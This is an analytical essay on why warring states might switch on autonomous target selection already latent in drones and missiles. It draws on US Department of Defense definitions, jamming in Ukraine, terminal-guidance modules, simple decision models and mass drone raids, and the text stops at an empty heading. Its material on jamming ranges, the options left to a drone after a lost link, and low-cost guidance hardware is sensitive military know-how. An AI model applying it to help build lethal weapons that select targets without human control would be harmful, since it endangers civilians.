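# Wartime pressures to switch on autonomy already built into weapons

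## Latent autonomy and the limits that restrain it

A person operates an ordinary armed drone remotely, watching video from its camera, choosing a target and sending the command to attack. The operator link, a radio, satellite or cable connection, carries the video and commands. Many remotely operated weapons could find and attack targets without a person if someone changed their software, a software setting, or the orders of the unit that uses them. Armed forces often hold this ability back in peacetime. One argument in arms control is that this restraint may not outlast the first days of a serious war, when the enemy jams operator links, attacks come too fast for people to judge, and each government suspects that the other already lets its weapons attack without waiting for operators.

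Sauer (2021), in *Stepping back from the brink*, divides an attack into finding a target, fixing its position, tracking it, selecting it, engaging it with force and assessing the result. The pilot of a quadcopter carrying a camera and a small explosive charge performs nearly all of these steps, though the drone may already fly itself between waypoints. The drone can already make out, reach and strike a target, because the pilot depends on the same camera and motors. To pick its own targets, it would still need a program that recognises, say, an armoured vehicle in the picture, a rule about which recognised vehicles to attack, and permission to proceed at the point where it now waits for a command. It may also need a more powerful processor to run the program on board.

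Sauer writes that once a weapon has the right sensors and actuators, its autonomy depends mainly on software, which anyone can copy at almost no cost. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, Altmann and Sauer (2017) judged that engineers could already make a remotely controlled combat drone fire by itself using a simple pattern-recognising algorithm. They expected such crude weapons to fall short of a professional military's standards of reliability and lawfulness. Computer vision has improved since, and by 2021 Sauer thought it was spreading autonomous targeting beyond the few niches where it had long been used.

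### Autonomous, supervised and semi-autonomous weapons

The most widely used definitions come from the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the directive that governs how the American armed forces develop and use weapons with autonomous functions. In June 2026 President Trump told the Pentagon to rewrite it (Liang, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026), but its terms were already in use well beyond the Pentagon.

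In that text, an autonomous weapon system is one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. One type, the operator-supervised autonomous weapon system, does not need a person's approval to engage, but a person watches it and can stop an engagement. A semi-autonomous weapon system should engage only the individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected.

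The line between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons therefore falls at target selection, and a semi-autonomous weapon can still automate a good deal. Software may search for possible targets, track them, rank them and time the shot. It may also provide terminal guidance, which steers the weapon over the last stretch to a target that a person has picked. Early versions of the Switchblade 600, an American loitering munition (an explosive drone that can circle over an area before it dives), worked this way, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. The munition could keep pursuing its chosen target when the data link failed. In Operation Spiderweb, the Ukrainian raid on Russian airfields in June 2025, operators chose the target groups on their screens, and the drones could adjust their flight and finish the attack after losing the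 signal.

A specific target group is something like one particular formation of enemy tanks. The directive's glossary rules out a general class, such as every tank of a given model, so a drone told to attack any such tank it finds is autonomous even though a person wrote the instructions. The directive is less clear about cases in between. Just Security describes a hypothetical brigade that launches a swarm at a tank formation scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered, and the directive does not settle whether the drones may search for them one by one. In a war, units could gradually move into autonomous use through cases like this one without anyone changing the software.

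The definitions also overlap. A weapon counts as autonomous if it *can* select and engage targets by itself, and as semi-autonomous if people *intend* it to engage only targets an operator has selected, so some weapons are both. Latent autonomy here means what these weapons share: an ability to select and engage targets that a weapon has, or that someone could quickly give it, but that its users leave unused. The switch is the change of software, setting or order that puts this ability to use.

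Weapons with latent autonomy are already in service. Just Security describes some that can operate fully autonomously but that armed forces use as semi-autonomous "by doctrine and policy alone". Its main example is the Altius family of drones from the American company Anduril. These drones can recognise and track targets and coordinate attacks among themselves. Anduril has marketed them as needing only an operator's supervision, but its chief executive said in a 2023 interview that a person still decides whether to attack when an Altius finds a potential target. *Loitering munitions legal rules for autonomy in weapon systems* (2023), a blog post for the International Committee of the Red Cross, finds a similar "latent capability" in several loitering munitions and warns that warring parties might use it. One weapon it discusses, the Turkish Kargu-2, has both an autonomous and a manual mode.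 A 2021 report to the UN Security Council described the drone's use in Libya against convoys and retreating fighters, with no data connection to an operator. The manufacturer disputes that the drone acted autonomously, and analysts still disagree about whether it did.

Other weapons are openly autonomous. The Israeli Harpy, in use since the early 1990s, attacks radar transmitters without a person choosing them, and air defence systems such as Phalanx and Patriot can fire on incoming missiles without human input. Few governments object to these weapons, because they attack a narrow range of targets, mostly machines. The debate about switching on autonomy in wartime concerns the much larger stock of weapons that could attack vehicles, buildings and people.

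### Where a limit can sit

A quadcopter's design, a setting or an order may limit its autonomy, and war can undo some of these limits much faster than others.

A design limit means that the weapon lacks something it would need to act autonomously, such as a processor able to run target recognition, or that its trigger physically requires a signal from the operator. These limits last longest, because a warship or combat aircraft may need years of redesign and testing before it can do something new. Small drones are a partial exception, since armies lose them quickly and factories can bring in an improved model within months or even weeks. Rules about design can be weaker than they sound. The US directive requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but a weapon can meet that standard and still have a mode in which nobody exercises any judgment.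 It also requires weapons with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes to go through the same senior approval as autonomous ones.

A limit in the settings leaves the autonomous mode on board but switched off, so a technician can enable it in minutes. If the mode is not on board, engineers have to write the software, train it on images of the enemy's equipment, test it and send it out to the units, which probably takes weeks at the least. Some safety rules shorten this process. The American directive on autonomous weapons requires officials to verify, before fielding such a weapon, that engineers can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behaviour, and a force that can send out a correction quickly can send out a new targeting mode just as quickly. The directive also requires anti-tamper protections, but these are meant to keep intruders out and do not stop the weapon's owner from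 changing it.

Orders are the quickest limit to change. The weapon can act on its own, and its configuration may even permit it, but doctrine, rules of engagement or national policy forbid the crew to let it. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons bars America's combatant commanders, who run its military operations around the world, from using or modifying weapons outside the approved categories without permission. The directive sets conditions but is not a ban. Breaking Defense (2023) quoted Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who oversaw its update, as saying that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system". Someone with enough authority can reverse an order by sending a message. Procedure may slow this down, but the American procedure includes a waiver for urgent military need.

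Armed forces usually combine these limits. Sauer distinguishes control that designers build in from control that commanders exercise in use. In his example, designers let a frigate's defensive system fire only at incoming anti-ship missiles, and the crew puts it in autonomous mode only for short periods on the open sea. He regards that as human control even though the machine selects the targets. An AI-assisted tank gun in a city would need a person to trigger every shell.

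Ukraine appears to limit autonomy in its weapons largely through policy. Officially, the country fields no system that can select and engage targets without a person, and it prohibits the use of AI in the final stage of an interception. In August 2026, Small Wars Journal (2026) discussed a claim by Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer, about a test of autonomous weapons. Kyiv has not confirmed the test. One developer's statement is weak evidence that the policy has given way, but outside observers cannot easily disprove it.

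### The checkbox

Altmann and Sauer wrote in 2017 that autonomy might consist of "little more than a checkbox to be clicked on a graphical user interface". An autonomous weapon and a remotely controlled one may then look identical. Older arms control relied on counting. The nuclear treaties between Washington and Moscow set rules for counting weapons, and the 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe did the same for military hardware. Counting drones would not show whether they operate autonomously. An inspector would have to examine the software, which Altmann and Sauer think no state would permit. Even if a state did, it could change the software back within minutes of the inspection. Altmann and Sauer suggest relying instead on records of human control that investigators could examine after a suspected violation.

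This argument rests on the nature of software, and nobody has tested it in a real inspection. It is strongest for weapons that already carry everything they need for autonomy. Lawfare, discussing how investigators might examine captured drones, points out that an AI chip does not prove a drone was autonomous, but the absence of one is strong evidence that it was not. A limit in the design can therefore leave physical evidence for someone who obtains the weapon and opens it up, while a limit in a setting or an order leaves much less.

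The chip test also has a gap, because the software that selects targets need not be inside the drone. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, argues that the software which fuses sensor data and decides what to strike should count as a weapon system in its own right. A drone with a plain processor could receive its targets from a program on a distant server, but it would need a working link. If the purpose of switching on autonomy is to keep drones fighting under jamming, the computing has to be on board, and the hardware is informative again.

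### Crisis stability, the security dilemma and the commitment problem

Three ideas from the study of war explain why an invisible setting might matter to governments as well as to engineers.

Crisis stability means that neither side in a crisis gains by striking or escalating first. The idea comes from nuclear strategy. In a 1985 passage that Altmann and Sauer quote, the US Office of Technology Assessment called weapons destabilizing if they added significant incentives to attack quickly, before anyone could collect reliable information. Altmann and Sauer apply the same test to autonomous weapons.

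A security dilemma arises when the steps one state takes to protect itself make other states less safe, so they respond in kind and everyone may end up worse off. A government that prepares target-selection software purely as insurance against jamming gives its rival a reason to do the same.

In a commitment problem, two states would both gain from an agreement, but one or both will later have reason to break it, and no higher authority can make them keep it. Because both foresee this, they may never reach the agreement or never rely on it. A promise to keep people in control of drones creates a commitment problem if keeping it requires little sacrifice in peacetime but a great deal in war.

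### The argument in steps

From peacetime limit to wartime switch, the argument runs as follows.

1. In peacetime a state owns weapons with latent autonomy. It holds the ability back through a setting or an order, often under a restraint commitment, meaning a law, treaty, policy or pledge by which it limits its use of autonomy in weapons.
2. Its adversary is in the same position, and neither can tell from outside whether the other's weapons still wait for their operators.
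3. War begins. Jamming cuts operator links, and weapons that depend on a person lose much of their use.
4. Fast or massed attacks leave people too little time to judge each target.
5. Each government knows that the other is under the same pressures and fears being second. This is the first-switch incentive: the gain a state expects from switching before its adversary does, or the loss it expects from being late.
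6. The pressures in steps 3 to 5 outweigh the reasons commanders have to keep people in control.
7. Someone with the authority to lift the limit lifts it. The switch takes minutes or weeks, because the weapons need little or no new hardware.
8. Both governments can foresee this before any war. Each discounts the other's restraint commitment, prepares its own switch, and in a crisis may feel pushed to act early.

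Any one of the pressures in steps 3 to 5 might be enough, so a war with little jamming would weaken the argument without ending it. Step 6 has no substitute. Altmann and Sauer want a ban on autonomous weapons, but they grant that militaries have a reason to keep people involved in decisions, because machines might attack their own side faster than anyone can intervene. If commanders give that risk enough weight, they will not switch on autonomy, however bad the jamming. The fear in step 5 depends on step 2, and would ease if governments could see each other's settings. Step 8 can do damage even if step 7 never happens, since governments act on what they expect.

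The switch in step 7 can also be partial. A government might let its drones select warships on the open sea, or vehicles along a stretch of front that civilians have left, but still require a person to select targets in towns.

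## Jamming and the loss of the operator link

Jamming has the longest wartime record of the three pressures, because both armies in Ukraine have spent years trying to cut the link between the other side's drones and their operators. How a jammed drone responds depends on its equipment and software. Some crash, and Ukrainian investigators say a few drones never had an operator link.

### Where an attack loses its link

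The most common strike drone of the war in Ukraine is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small quadcopter that carries an explosive charge. The pilot wears goggles that show the view from the drone's camera. Jajcay (2025), in *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck*, describes six months on an FPV team in the Donbas. After a commander requests a strike, the team prepares a drone and waits for a free radio frequency. The wait can last half an hour when a dozen teams share a handful of frequencies. The pilot then follows a navigator's directions towards the target, looks for it, descends and dives. In the best conditions, the whole process takes about 15 minutes.

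Even without jamming, the link is weakest at the end of the flight. The pilot may be 10 km away, and hills and buildings block the signal as the drone descends. Some pilots climb, point the drone at the target and let momentum carry it the rest of the way, which makes the drone less accurate against anything as small as a doorway.

CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study based on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers, describes two Russian jamming methods. Large, generator-powered jammers disrupt signals over wide areas, and portable ones protect a radius of 200 to 300 m around something valuable. Radio power falls with the square of distance, so in open air a jammer 200 m from the drone reaches it 2,500 times as strongly as an equally powerful transmitter 10 km away.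 A pilot can therefore keep control until the last seconds of the flight and then lose it. Friendly jammers can also disrupt Ukrainian drones. Jajcay recalls Ukrainian infantry who switched theirs on whenever they heard a drone, without waiting to learn whose it was.

Long-range drones often steer by satellite navigation, which an enemy can also jam. A drone that loses just its navigation may still have a person watching its camera. Only the loss of the operator link raises the question of who chooses the target, even if the drone can still determine its exact position.

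### What the drone can do next

A drone without its operator has five broad options.

| What the drone does | What it needs on board | Who chose the target |
|---|---|---|
| Abort: land, crash or self-destruct | Very little | Nobody, as no attack follows |
| Return to base | Navigation that works without the operator | Nobody, as no attack follows |
| Wait: circle or hold course until the link comes back | An autopilot | The operator, if the link comes back |
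| Continue to a target already picked | A stored position, or a camera and computer that track the target | The operator, before the link failed |
| Search for a new target | A camera, a computer, recognition software and a rule for attacking what it recognises | The software |

A person chooses the target in the second-to-last row of the table but not in the last. The 2012 version of the Pentagon's directive drew its rule for lost links at the same point. In the last row, a person may still have launched the drone and chosen the area it flies to.

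Cheap FPV drones rarely get beyond the first row. The ones Jajcay flew had no compass, satellite receiver or inertial navigation, so they could not navigate home. Aborting can also cause harm, because an armed drone has to come down somewhere. Stanovych (2026) reports in *Russian drones knocked off target over Kyiv now strike wherever they happen* that Serhii Beskrestnov, a technology adviser to President Zelenskyy, warned that Russian drones diverted from their targets now attack wherever they are.

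The VGI-9, which drone makers described to CSIS as one of the most widely used targeting systems, shows the pilot how badly jamming is affecting the signal. The pilot can then engage a "cruise control" that locks height, speed and direction, so that the drone flies straight through the jammed zone. If the link returns on the far side, the pilot looks for a target and locks on to it, and the software then flies the drone to impact. If the link does not return, the drone flies on with nothing to attack, although software able to pick a target could still use it for a strike.

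The Ukrainian company The Fourth Law sells a terminal guidance module, consisting of a camera and a small computer board with software, for about $50 to $100. In a demonstration for CSIS, the pilot zoomed in on a moving truck and flipped one switch, and the software took over the flight. The company was also testing neural networks that would find targets without the pilot, as a later stage of the same product line. Armies buy terminal guidance to get through jamming, but each module also gives a drone most of the hardware needed for autonomous targeting.

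### When software beats a weak link

A simple model shows when a commander would want software to do the choosing. Suppose the commander can send the same drone in one of two ways. A pilot can fly it all the way to impact, or software can find and attack a target. Let *l* be the chance that the link lasts to impact and *p* the hit rate if it does. If the link fails, the piloted drone hits nothing, so each one is worth *l* × *p* hits on average. Let *q* be the hit rate under software, *e* the chance that the software hits the wrong thing, and *c* the cost of that mistake in units of one hit. If *c* is 2, the commander would give up two hits to avoid one such mistake. The commander prefers software when

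*q* − *c* × *e* > *l* × *p*

With the invented values *p* = 0.6, *q* = 0.4, *e* = 0.1 and *c* = 2, the software is worth 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 hits per drone and the pilot is worth 0.6 × *l*. The two are equal at *l* = 1/3, so the commander keeps the pilot if more than a third of links survive and switches to the software if fewer do. The commander makes that switch even though the software hits less often than a pilot with a working link and sometimes hits the wrong thing.

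The break-even point depends heavily on *c*. A commander who gives mistakes no weight (*c* = 0) would switch to software once fewer than two thirds of links survive. One who counts a mistake as four lost hits would never switch, even with every link cut, because at that weight the software's net value is zero. Pilots also make mistakes, so *e* is best read as how much higher the software's chance of error is than a pilot's.

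A commander can also combine the two methods by letting the pilot fly while the link holds and the software take over only if it breaks. Each drone is then worth *l* × *p* + (1 − *l*) × (*q* − *c* × *e*), which is better than the pilot alone whenever *q* exceeds *c* × *e* and some links fail, so there is no longer a threshold for *l*. With the invented numbers and 70% of links surviving, this fallback raises the value of a drone modestly, from 0.42 hits to 0.48. With 20% surviving, it raises the value from 0.12 to 0.28. An order that permits software to choose "only if the link is lost" can therefore look like a small exception when a government issues it in peacetime. Under jamming that broke 80% of links, the same order would leave four attacks out of five to software without any further decision.

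The formula does not account for where drones lose their links, which is not random. If friendly infantry jam a drone overhead, as Jajcay saw them do, and its fallback is to search for targets, it starts searching above its own side. The value of *e* is therefore probably higher after a lost link than in an average attack.

Terminal guidance weakens the case for letting software choose targets, because the link has to last only until the pilot has marked the target, which may happen well outside the jammer's range. According to CSIS, the software can recognise a target in combat from about 1 km away on average, several times the radius of a portable jammer. If, again with invented numbers, half of all links last until lock-on and 70% of the locked-on drones hit, each drone would average 0.35 hits, against 0.2 for software that does everything. Autonomous targeting would do better only if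 more than about 70% of links failed before lock-on.

### Losses and hit rates in Ukraine

The right-hand side of the inequality, *l* × *p*, is the hit rate that pilots achieve. By Jajcay's own count, 43% of his team's sorties hit the intended target and the charge went off. Enemy jamming brought down 31%, the team's own side jammed about 3%, and interference from other drones ruined at least another 3%. Roughly 63% of links therefore survived, and pilots hit with about 68% of the drones whose links held. Pilots on that team would have done much better than the hypothetical software above.

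These figures come from one team in one sector with heavy fighting, and they are skewed in both directions. Commanders sometimes insisted on flights into areas where enemy jammers were almost certainly running, which raised the losses. But the figures exclude missions the team refused because of interference, bad weather or technical faults. Including them would lower the success rate to between 20% and 30%.

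The operators CSIS interviewed gave lower figures, saying that FPV missions typically succeeded only 10 to 15% of the time and that even highly skilled pilots reached 30 to 50%. With terminal guidance, CSIS puts the success rate at around 70 to 80%, so that one or two drones can do the work of eight or nine. It calls this a three- to fourfold improvement, which fits only if the starting rate is about 20%. Some interviewees sell the software, and CSIS doesn't say how many flights the figures are based on. The improvement is probably real, since soldiers keep asking for these drones, but its size is uncertain. One pilot told Reuters, in an account relayed by The Gaze in November 2025, that he could never have hit what looked like a tank about 20 km away without the extra guidance.

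Using 70 or 80% as *q* in the model would be a mistake, because in those attacks a person had already found and confirmed the target, and the software only had to keep tracking it. Finding the right target is harder. The most important number for the argument is the hit rate of software that does both, which neither Jajcay nor CSIS gives.

Terminal guidance was rare at first. By CSIS's count, Ukraine bought nearly 2 million drones in 2024, of which 10,000, or about 0.5%, were AI-enhanced. Kateryna Bondar, a CSIS researcher, told Breaking Defense in March 2025 that she thought the military wanted at least half of that year's purchases to have AI guidance, which would have meant about a million drones. By August 2026, a considerable share of modern Ukrainian drones could lock on to a target picked by the operator and finish the attack after losing the link, according to Dmytro Zhluktenko, an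 analyst with the 413th unmanned systems regiment and a former drone operator. He is cited in 24 Канал's *Навіть попри те, що росіяни глушать зв'язок* (2026), a Ukrainian news report based on a Business Insider article.

The best-known case of software finishing an attack is Operation Spiderweb, the June 2025 raid on Russian airfields with drones that trucks had secretly carried close by. According to 24 Канал, drones that lost their signal followed a programmed route and struck their assigned targets. The report does not give the number of drones that did this, so it is unclear how much the software contributed to the raid's success. Operators had already picked the target groups, so the raid provides little evidence about software that starts an attack rather than completing one.

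### Drones that search for their own targets

The evidence for software that chooses its own targets comes mostly from Zaporizhzhia, a city in southern Ukraine. On July 6, 2026 a Russian Molniya, a cheap winged attack drone, exploded near a gas station there and killed three people. In August, Kramer (2026) reported in the New York Times article *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* that software had guided the drone. According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), Russian operators had sent the drone to that gas station, and its software picked a target there during the final stretch of the flight. Investigators believe that Russian engineers had trained the software to recognise propane tanks. The drone failed to get round a nearby building and exploded before reaching the tanks,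 so the immediate cause of the deaths seems to have been poor flying, regardless of which target the software had chosen.

Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of the same investigation, lists the reasons for thinking that no person was in control. The Molniya drones that investigators examined had cameras but no antennas. The one that killed the three people flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted a radio signal. The drones contained Nvidia Jetson Orin minicomputers, which cost a few hundred dollars. Ukrainian experts said the unencrypted data on the computer contained images of the terrain and code showing which kinds of targets the software was meant to attack.

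Nearly all of this comes from Ukrainian officials and experts, who have an interest in how the world sees Russian weapons. Reporters photographed the modules in two other wrecked drones, and Nvidia confirmed from the pictures what they were. The missing antennas are strong evidence that nobody was steering, but they do not show that the software chose a target, because a drone with a stored map and no radio could also fly to a fixed point. The claim that the software chose a target depends on Ukrainian experts' reading of the code.

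It is also unclear whether to call the weapon autonomous or semi-autonomous. A person chose the gas station, then the software chose the object within it. Someone defending the Russian practice could argue that the operator selected a target group, that particular gas station, so the drone was only semi-autonomous.

Ukraine says Russia has been testing such drones in Zaporizhzhia since May 2026. Three days before the fatal strike, *AI-Controlled Russian Drones Spotted in Mass Use in Zaporizhzhia* (Zakharchenko, 2026) reported that the new Molniyas might escape conventional drone detectors. The likely reason is that they send no radio signals, which many detectors rely on to find drones. Removing the operator link thus has a benefit unrelated to jamming, and better radios would not provide it.

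These drones are an imperfect example of switching on built-in autonomy. The autonomous Molniya is a modified design with a computer and no antenna, and nobody seems to have simply activated a function already present in the remotely piloted version. The redesign was cheap and quick, but it cannot be reversed in flight because nobody can call the drone back.

Ukraine is working on similar systems. According to Meduza, former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov has said that Ukrainian forces are testing AI that selects targets independently in occupied Crimea. Meduza knew of no deaths from those tests. His statement is stronger evidence than the developer's claim about a test that Kyiv has not confirmed. An American-made drone may have the same ability. LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток уже неможливо* (2026), an interview about drone autonomy, recalls soldiers of Ukraine's Khartiia brigade saying that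 the Bumblebee, from former Google chief Eric Schmidt's company, picks out one target in a whole base, locks on and hits it. They said it could work with or without a pilot, including under jamming. Their account describes what the drone can do but not how the brigade uses it.

However, these programmes are small compared with the rest of the drone war. In August 2026 Meduza found that the two armies had used machine vision at scale only for the last stage of attacks on targets an operator had chosen. Valle (2026), in *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina*, gives a similar account from June, in which people fly the drones by hand until software steers the last part of the flight. Valle judges full autonomy hardly desirable for military reasons.

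### Keeping the link, or doing without it

Armies can also respond to jamming in ways that leave the choice of target with a person. Each of these raises *l* in the model or makes the link unnecessary, and each has limits.

A fiber-optic drone trails a thin cable that carries its video and commands, so there is no radio signal to jam. Vivdych (2026) reports in *20% to 70%* that these drones now make up 70% of those Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth. This is probably the best single piece of evidence against the idea that jamming must drive an army to autonomy, because a force under severe jamming came to rely mostly on drones that keep the pilot in control until impact.

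In 2025 Jajcay, who had not flown cable-controlled drones himself, heard from other operators that they were harder to fly. The cable can snag on obstacles, and a drone that circles a target or doubles back may tangle it and lose control. With 10 km of cable, the drone cost about twice as much as a radio-controlled one of similar range, and cable was in short supply. Several operators he spoke to resisted using them. The National Guard's figures suggest that supply has since improved. But a drone can fly no farther than its cable, so the method cannot be used for strikes deep behind the front.

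For longer distances, armies use relays, which pass the signal from one radio to the next. In a mesh network, each radio can connect to several others, so data can take another path when one connection fails. *'Very difficult to defeat'* (Moroziuk, 2026) describes how Russia uses such a network over Kyiv. Ground stations near the front or the border connect to the nearest drone, and the drones relay the signal to one another deep into Ukraine. In late September 2026, Russian forces released footage of a strike on a Kyiv business centre, in which a jet-powered drone hit the building while a second circled nearly 3 km up. According to Beskrestnov, the second drone relayed the signal and filmed the attack. The operator kept control although electronic warfare systems were deployed throughout the city.

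Ukraine's RAM-2X strike drone also carries a mesh radio. UNITED24 Media reports that its network can reroute signals automatically if jamming takes out a node. Satellite internet does a similar job with less equipment in the air. In southern Ukraine, Farrell (2026) found in *Inside the Ukrainian drone unit controlling Russian-occupied Crimea’s highways* that the 422nd Unmanned Systems Regiment flies its Zozulia attack drones from control rooms that can be anywhere in the country.

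The enemy can attack the relays that carry an operator's link. In August 2026 Ukrainian forces struck Russian drone bases and control infrastructure in occupied Crimea and Kherson, and Euromaidan Press (2026) lists relay points among the kinds of site the campaign aims at. Such sites would be attractive targets on the first day of a war. A satellite link can also depend on a private company. In February 2026 SpaceX blocked the unauthorised Starlink terminals that Russian forces had been using, and Russia turned to mesh radios instead. Even a good satellite link can fail during an attack. Zhluktenko said that the Hornet, an attack drone that uses Starlink, may lose its signal in sharp manoeuvres or a steep dive, and that its software then finishes the attack.

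Frequency-hopping radios resist jamming better because they change channel many times a second, so a jammer has to spread its power over a wide band or guess the next channel. In 2025 such radios, and digital transmission generally, were still rare on the FPV drones Jajcay saw, most of which used unencrypted analogue signals to keep costs down. Better radios would also help with crowded frequencies. But a hill could still block the signal, and a jammer next to the target would still have the advantage of being closer to the drone than the operator is.

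An army can also do without the link by approving targets before launch. Reuters' *On the ground with Ukraine's drone forces targeting Russia's battlefield rear* (2026) describes soldiers entering a target into each drone from a laptop in a corn field. Their commander named enemy field bases, ammunition depots and air defence systems as targets. Ukraine's longest-range drones take far more preparation. CSIS reports routes of more than 1,000 waypoints, and an operator of the Lyutyi, a drone Ukraine uses against oil refineries, described mission plans of 15 to 20 pages. Jamming satellite navigation no longer reliably stops such flights, because some drones compare camera images with stored pictures of the ground. *Russia equips Geran attack drones with image-based navigation using Google map imagery* (Murdoch, 2026) reports that Russia's long-range Geran drones now do this too.

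A depot does not move, but a tank or a mobile air defence launcher may have left by the time the drone arrives, and no operator is watching to see whether civilians have moved in. An army that wants to hit moving targets beyond the reach of its links must either give up those attacks or let software search for the targets. The pressure to switch on autonomy is therefore likely to be strongest for attacks on vehicles behind the front, and much weaker for attacks on refineries or on trenches that cable-guided drones can reach.

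Autonomy would also be useful if Russia stopped jamming altogether, because a drone with a reliable link still needs a pilot. Mykyta Rozhkov of the Ukrainian drone maker Frontline Robotics, cited by 24 Канал, says that autonomy lets one operator control several drones at once, which helps Ukraine because it has fewer soldiers than Russia.

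## Engagement speed and mass attacks

Even when nobody can jam the link to a weapon, the person operating it needs time to look at a target and decide what to do. A fast missile may leave a ship's crew less than a minute to respond. An operator with dozens of drones in the air may have enough time for any one of them but not for all. In both situations, software that selects targets would act sooner.

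### The defender's time budget

A defender's time budget runs from the moment of detection to the last moment when an order to fire still helps. It equals the detection distance divided by the closing speed, less the weapon's own reaction time:

*B* = *D* / *v* − *r*

The reaction time *r* covers everything after the order, such as aiming, firing and the interceptor's flight. Suppose a missile skims the sea toward a warship at 700 m per second. The curve of the Earth hides it from the ship's radar until it is about 30 km away, and it covers that distance in about 43 seconds. If ten such missiles arrive together and an operator needs 10 seconds to judge each one, the operator can judge four before counting reaction time. A reaction time of 5 seconds leaves 38 seconds, enough to judge only three.

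Three operators could cover all ten missiles if the weapon reacted instantly and each operator worked on different missiles. That estimate is based on a separate judgment for each missile, so one operator might also be enough. No civilian aircraft flies just above the sea at twice the speed of sound, so an operator who sees ten such tracks could reasonably order fire on all of them at once. That approach fails when the attacker mixes in decoys or uses slower weapons that look like ordinary aircraft on radar.

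If the operator does judge missiles one at a time, the default setting determines what happens to the other six. A weapon that fires only on approval lets them through. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon, which fires unless someone stops it, engages all ten, six of them without human review. The lack of time endangers the ship's crew under the first setting and anyone whose aircraft the software has mistaken for a missile under the second.

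Most of the weapons in the mass raids on Ukraine are much slower than this missile. The Shahed, a propeller-driven long-range attack drone, flies at about 185 km/h, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine spent three years learning to catch Russian drones*. The jet-powered Geran-4, which Russia first used in May 2026, can reach 400 to 500 km/h, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia turns to 500-km/h Geran-4 jet drones to outrun Kyiv's cheap interceptors*. The table assumes detection at 30 km and ignores reaction time.

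| Attacker | Time to cover 30 km | Decisions at 10 seconds each | Decisions at one minute each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile at 700 m per second | 43 seconds | 4 | 0 |
| Geran-4 at 500 km/h | 3.6 minutes | 21 | 3 |
| Shahed at 185 km/h | 9.7 minutes | 58 | 9 |

The last column draws on an argument by Noel Sharkey, a roboticist who campaigns for a ban on autonomous weapons. In Scientific American's *Fully Autonomous Weapons Pose Unique Dangers to Humankind*, he argues that people who think for less than a minute overlook contradictory information and suppress their doubts. A radar operator probably needs less than a minute to confirm that something is flying at 700 m per second, but deciding whether a van beside a depot belongs to the army probably takes more than ten seconds.

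Detection distance matters as much as speed. A crew that first notices a Geran-4 at 5 km has 36 seconds, less than it has against the missile. A defender can therefore gain time and keep the decision with a human by detecting threats farther away, for example with radars on aircraft or sensors closer to the front.

### One operator, many drones

An attacker has to approve strikes while the targets are still exposed. If 20 drones reach a column of 20 trucks that will scatter into the woods within a minute, an operator who takes 10 seconds over each truck can approve at most six attacks.

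Drones that arrive one by one can overload an operator too. Suppose each drone finds something worth judging every five minutes, and the operator takes 30 seconds to judge it. Ten drones then take up all of the operator's time, and with an eleventh the queue grows without end. In practice, fewer drones could cause a backlog, because sightings come in bunches. Sharkey describes a more extreme case, in which one person launches hundreds of drones. At best, that person could watch the attack and call it off if the link still worked.

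A shortage of trained operators also adds pressure to use autonomy, and the war in Ukraine needs a great many of them. Russia used 8,836 one-way attack drones in 24 hours in early December 2026, and more than 10,000 on one day in October, according to *Russia uses 8,836 kamikaze drones against Ukraine in 24 hours* (Katola, 2026). Long-range raids usually involve hundreds of drones, so nearly all of these must have been short-range drones at the front. At 15 minutes a sortie, the best case Jajcay described for his FPV team, 8,836 sorties would take about 2,200 hours, or 276 eight-hour shifts. The real number of crews is certainly much higher, since teams spend hours waiting for a frequency or a target, and each team has several members.

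Most of a drone pilot's work is flying, however. If a pilot spends 30 seconds of a 15-minute sortie choosing the target, software that did all the flying would let one person operate up to 30 drones and still choose every target. An army short of pilots can therefore get most of the relief it needs without autonomous target selection. The pressure to automate target selection too would come later, once it was the only work left for people.

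### Mass raids in 2025 and 2026

In one night in September 2025, Russia launched 805 drones and decoys and 13 missiles, at the time its largest drone raid of the war. Ukraine's air force reported stopping 747 of the drones and four of the missiles, according to DT Next. Ukrainian News counted 71 missiles in a Russian strike on February 3, 2026, the most in any strike of that winter's campaign. Russia's largest one-day drone attack up to June 2026 was on March 24, with 948 drones, according to Meduza's *Ukraine sends 992 drones at Russia in a single day* (2026).

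Ukraine's raids have since grown even larger. Russia's defence ministry said it shot down 1,336 Ukrainian drones on the night of November 15, and Moscow's mayor said around 600 had been heading for the capital (ABC News, *Ukraine fires 1,336 drones into Russia in one of war's largest attacks*, 2026). The ministry's previous high was 1,254 on October 29 (The Jerusalem Post, *Ukraine unleashes record drone barrage on Russia, damages Crimea bridge*). Two weeks after the November 15 raid, the ministry reported shooting down another 1,017 in one night (Culverwell, *Russia claims over 1,000 Ukrainian drones downed in one night*, 2026). Outsiders cannot verify these figures, which count only the drones Russia says it stopped.

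Totals like these overstate how much any one crew has to judge. Russia spread its March raid over 24 hours, according to BreakingNews.ie, so on average a drone arrived about every 90 seconds across the whole country. But attackers try to bunch their weapons. The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation that monitors the air war, describes drones and missiles converging on a few targets from several directions at once while decoys distract the defenders. It found that 1,077 drones got through in October 2025, compared with just under 100 that February.

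But even a tightly bunched raid does not take many people to judge. Suppose, as an extreme case, that all 600 drones bound for Moscow had come within half an hour. At 10 seconds each, four operators could have judged them all. At Sharkey's full minute, it would have taken 20 operators, and a capital's air defence can surely find that many. Shooting the drones down by hand takes many more people. If a pilot needs ten minutes to fly an interceptor drone into each attacker, the same raid would occupy 200 pilots for the half hour.

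### Automated interceptors

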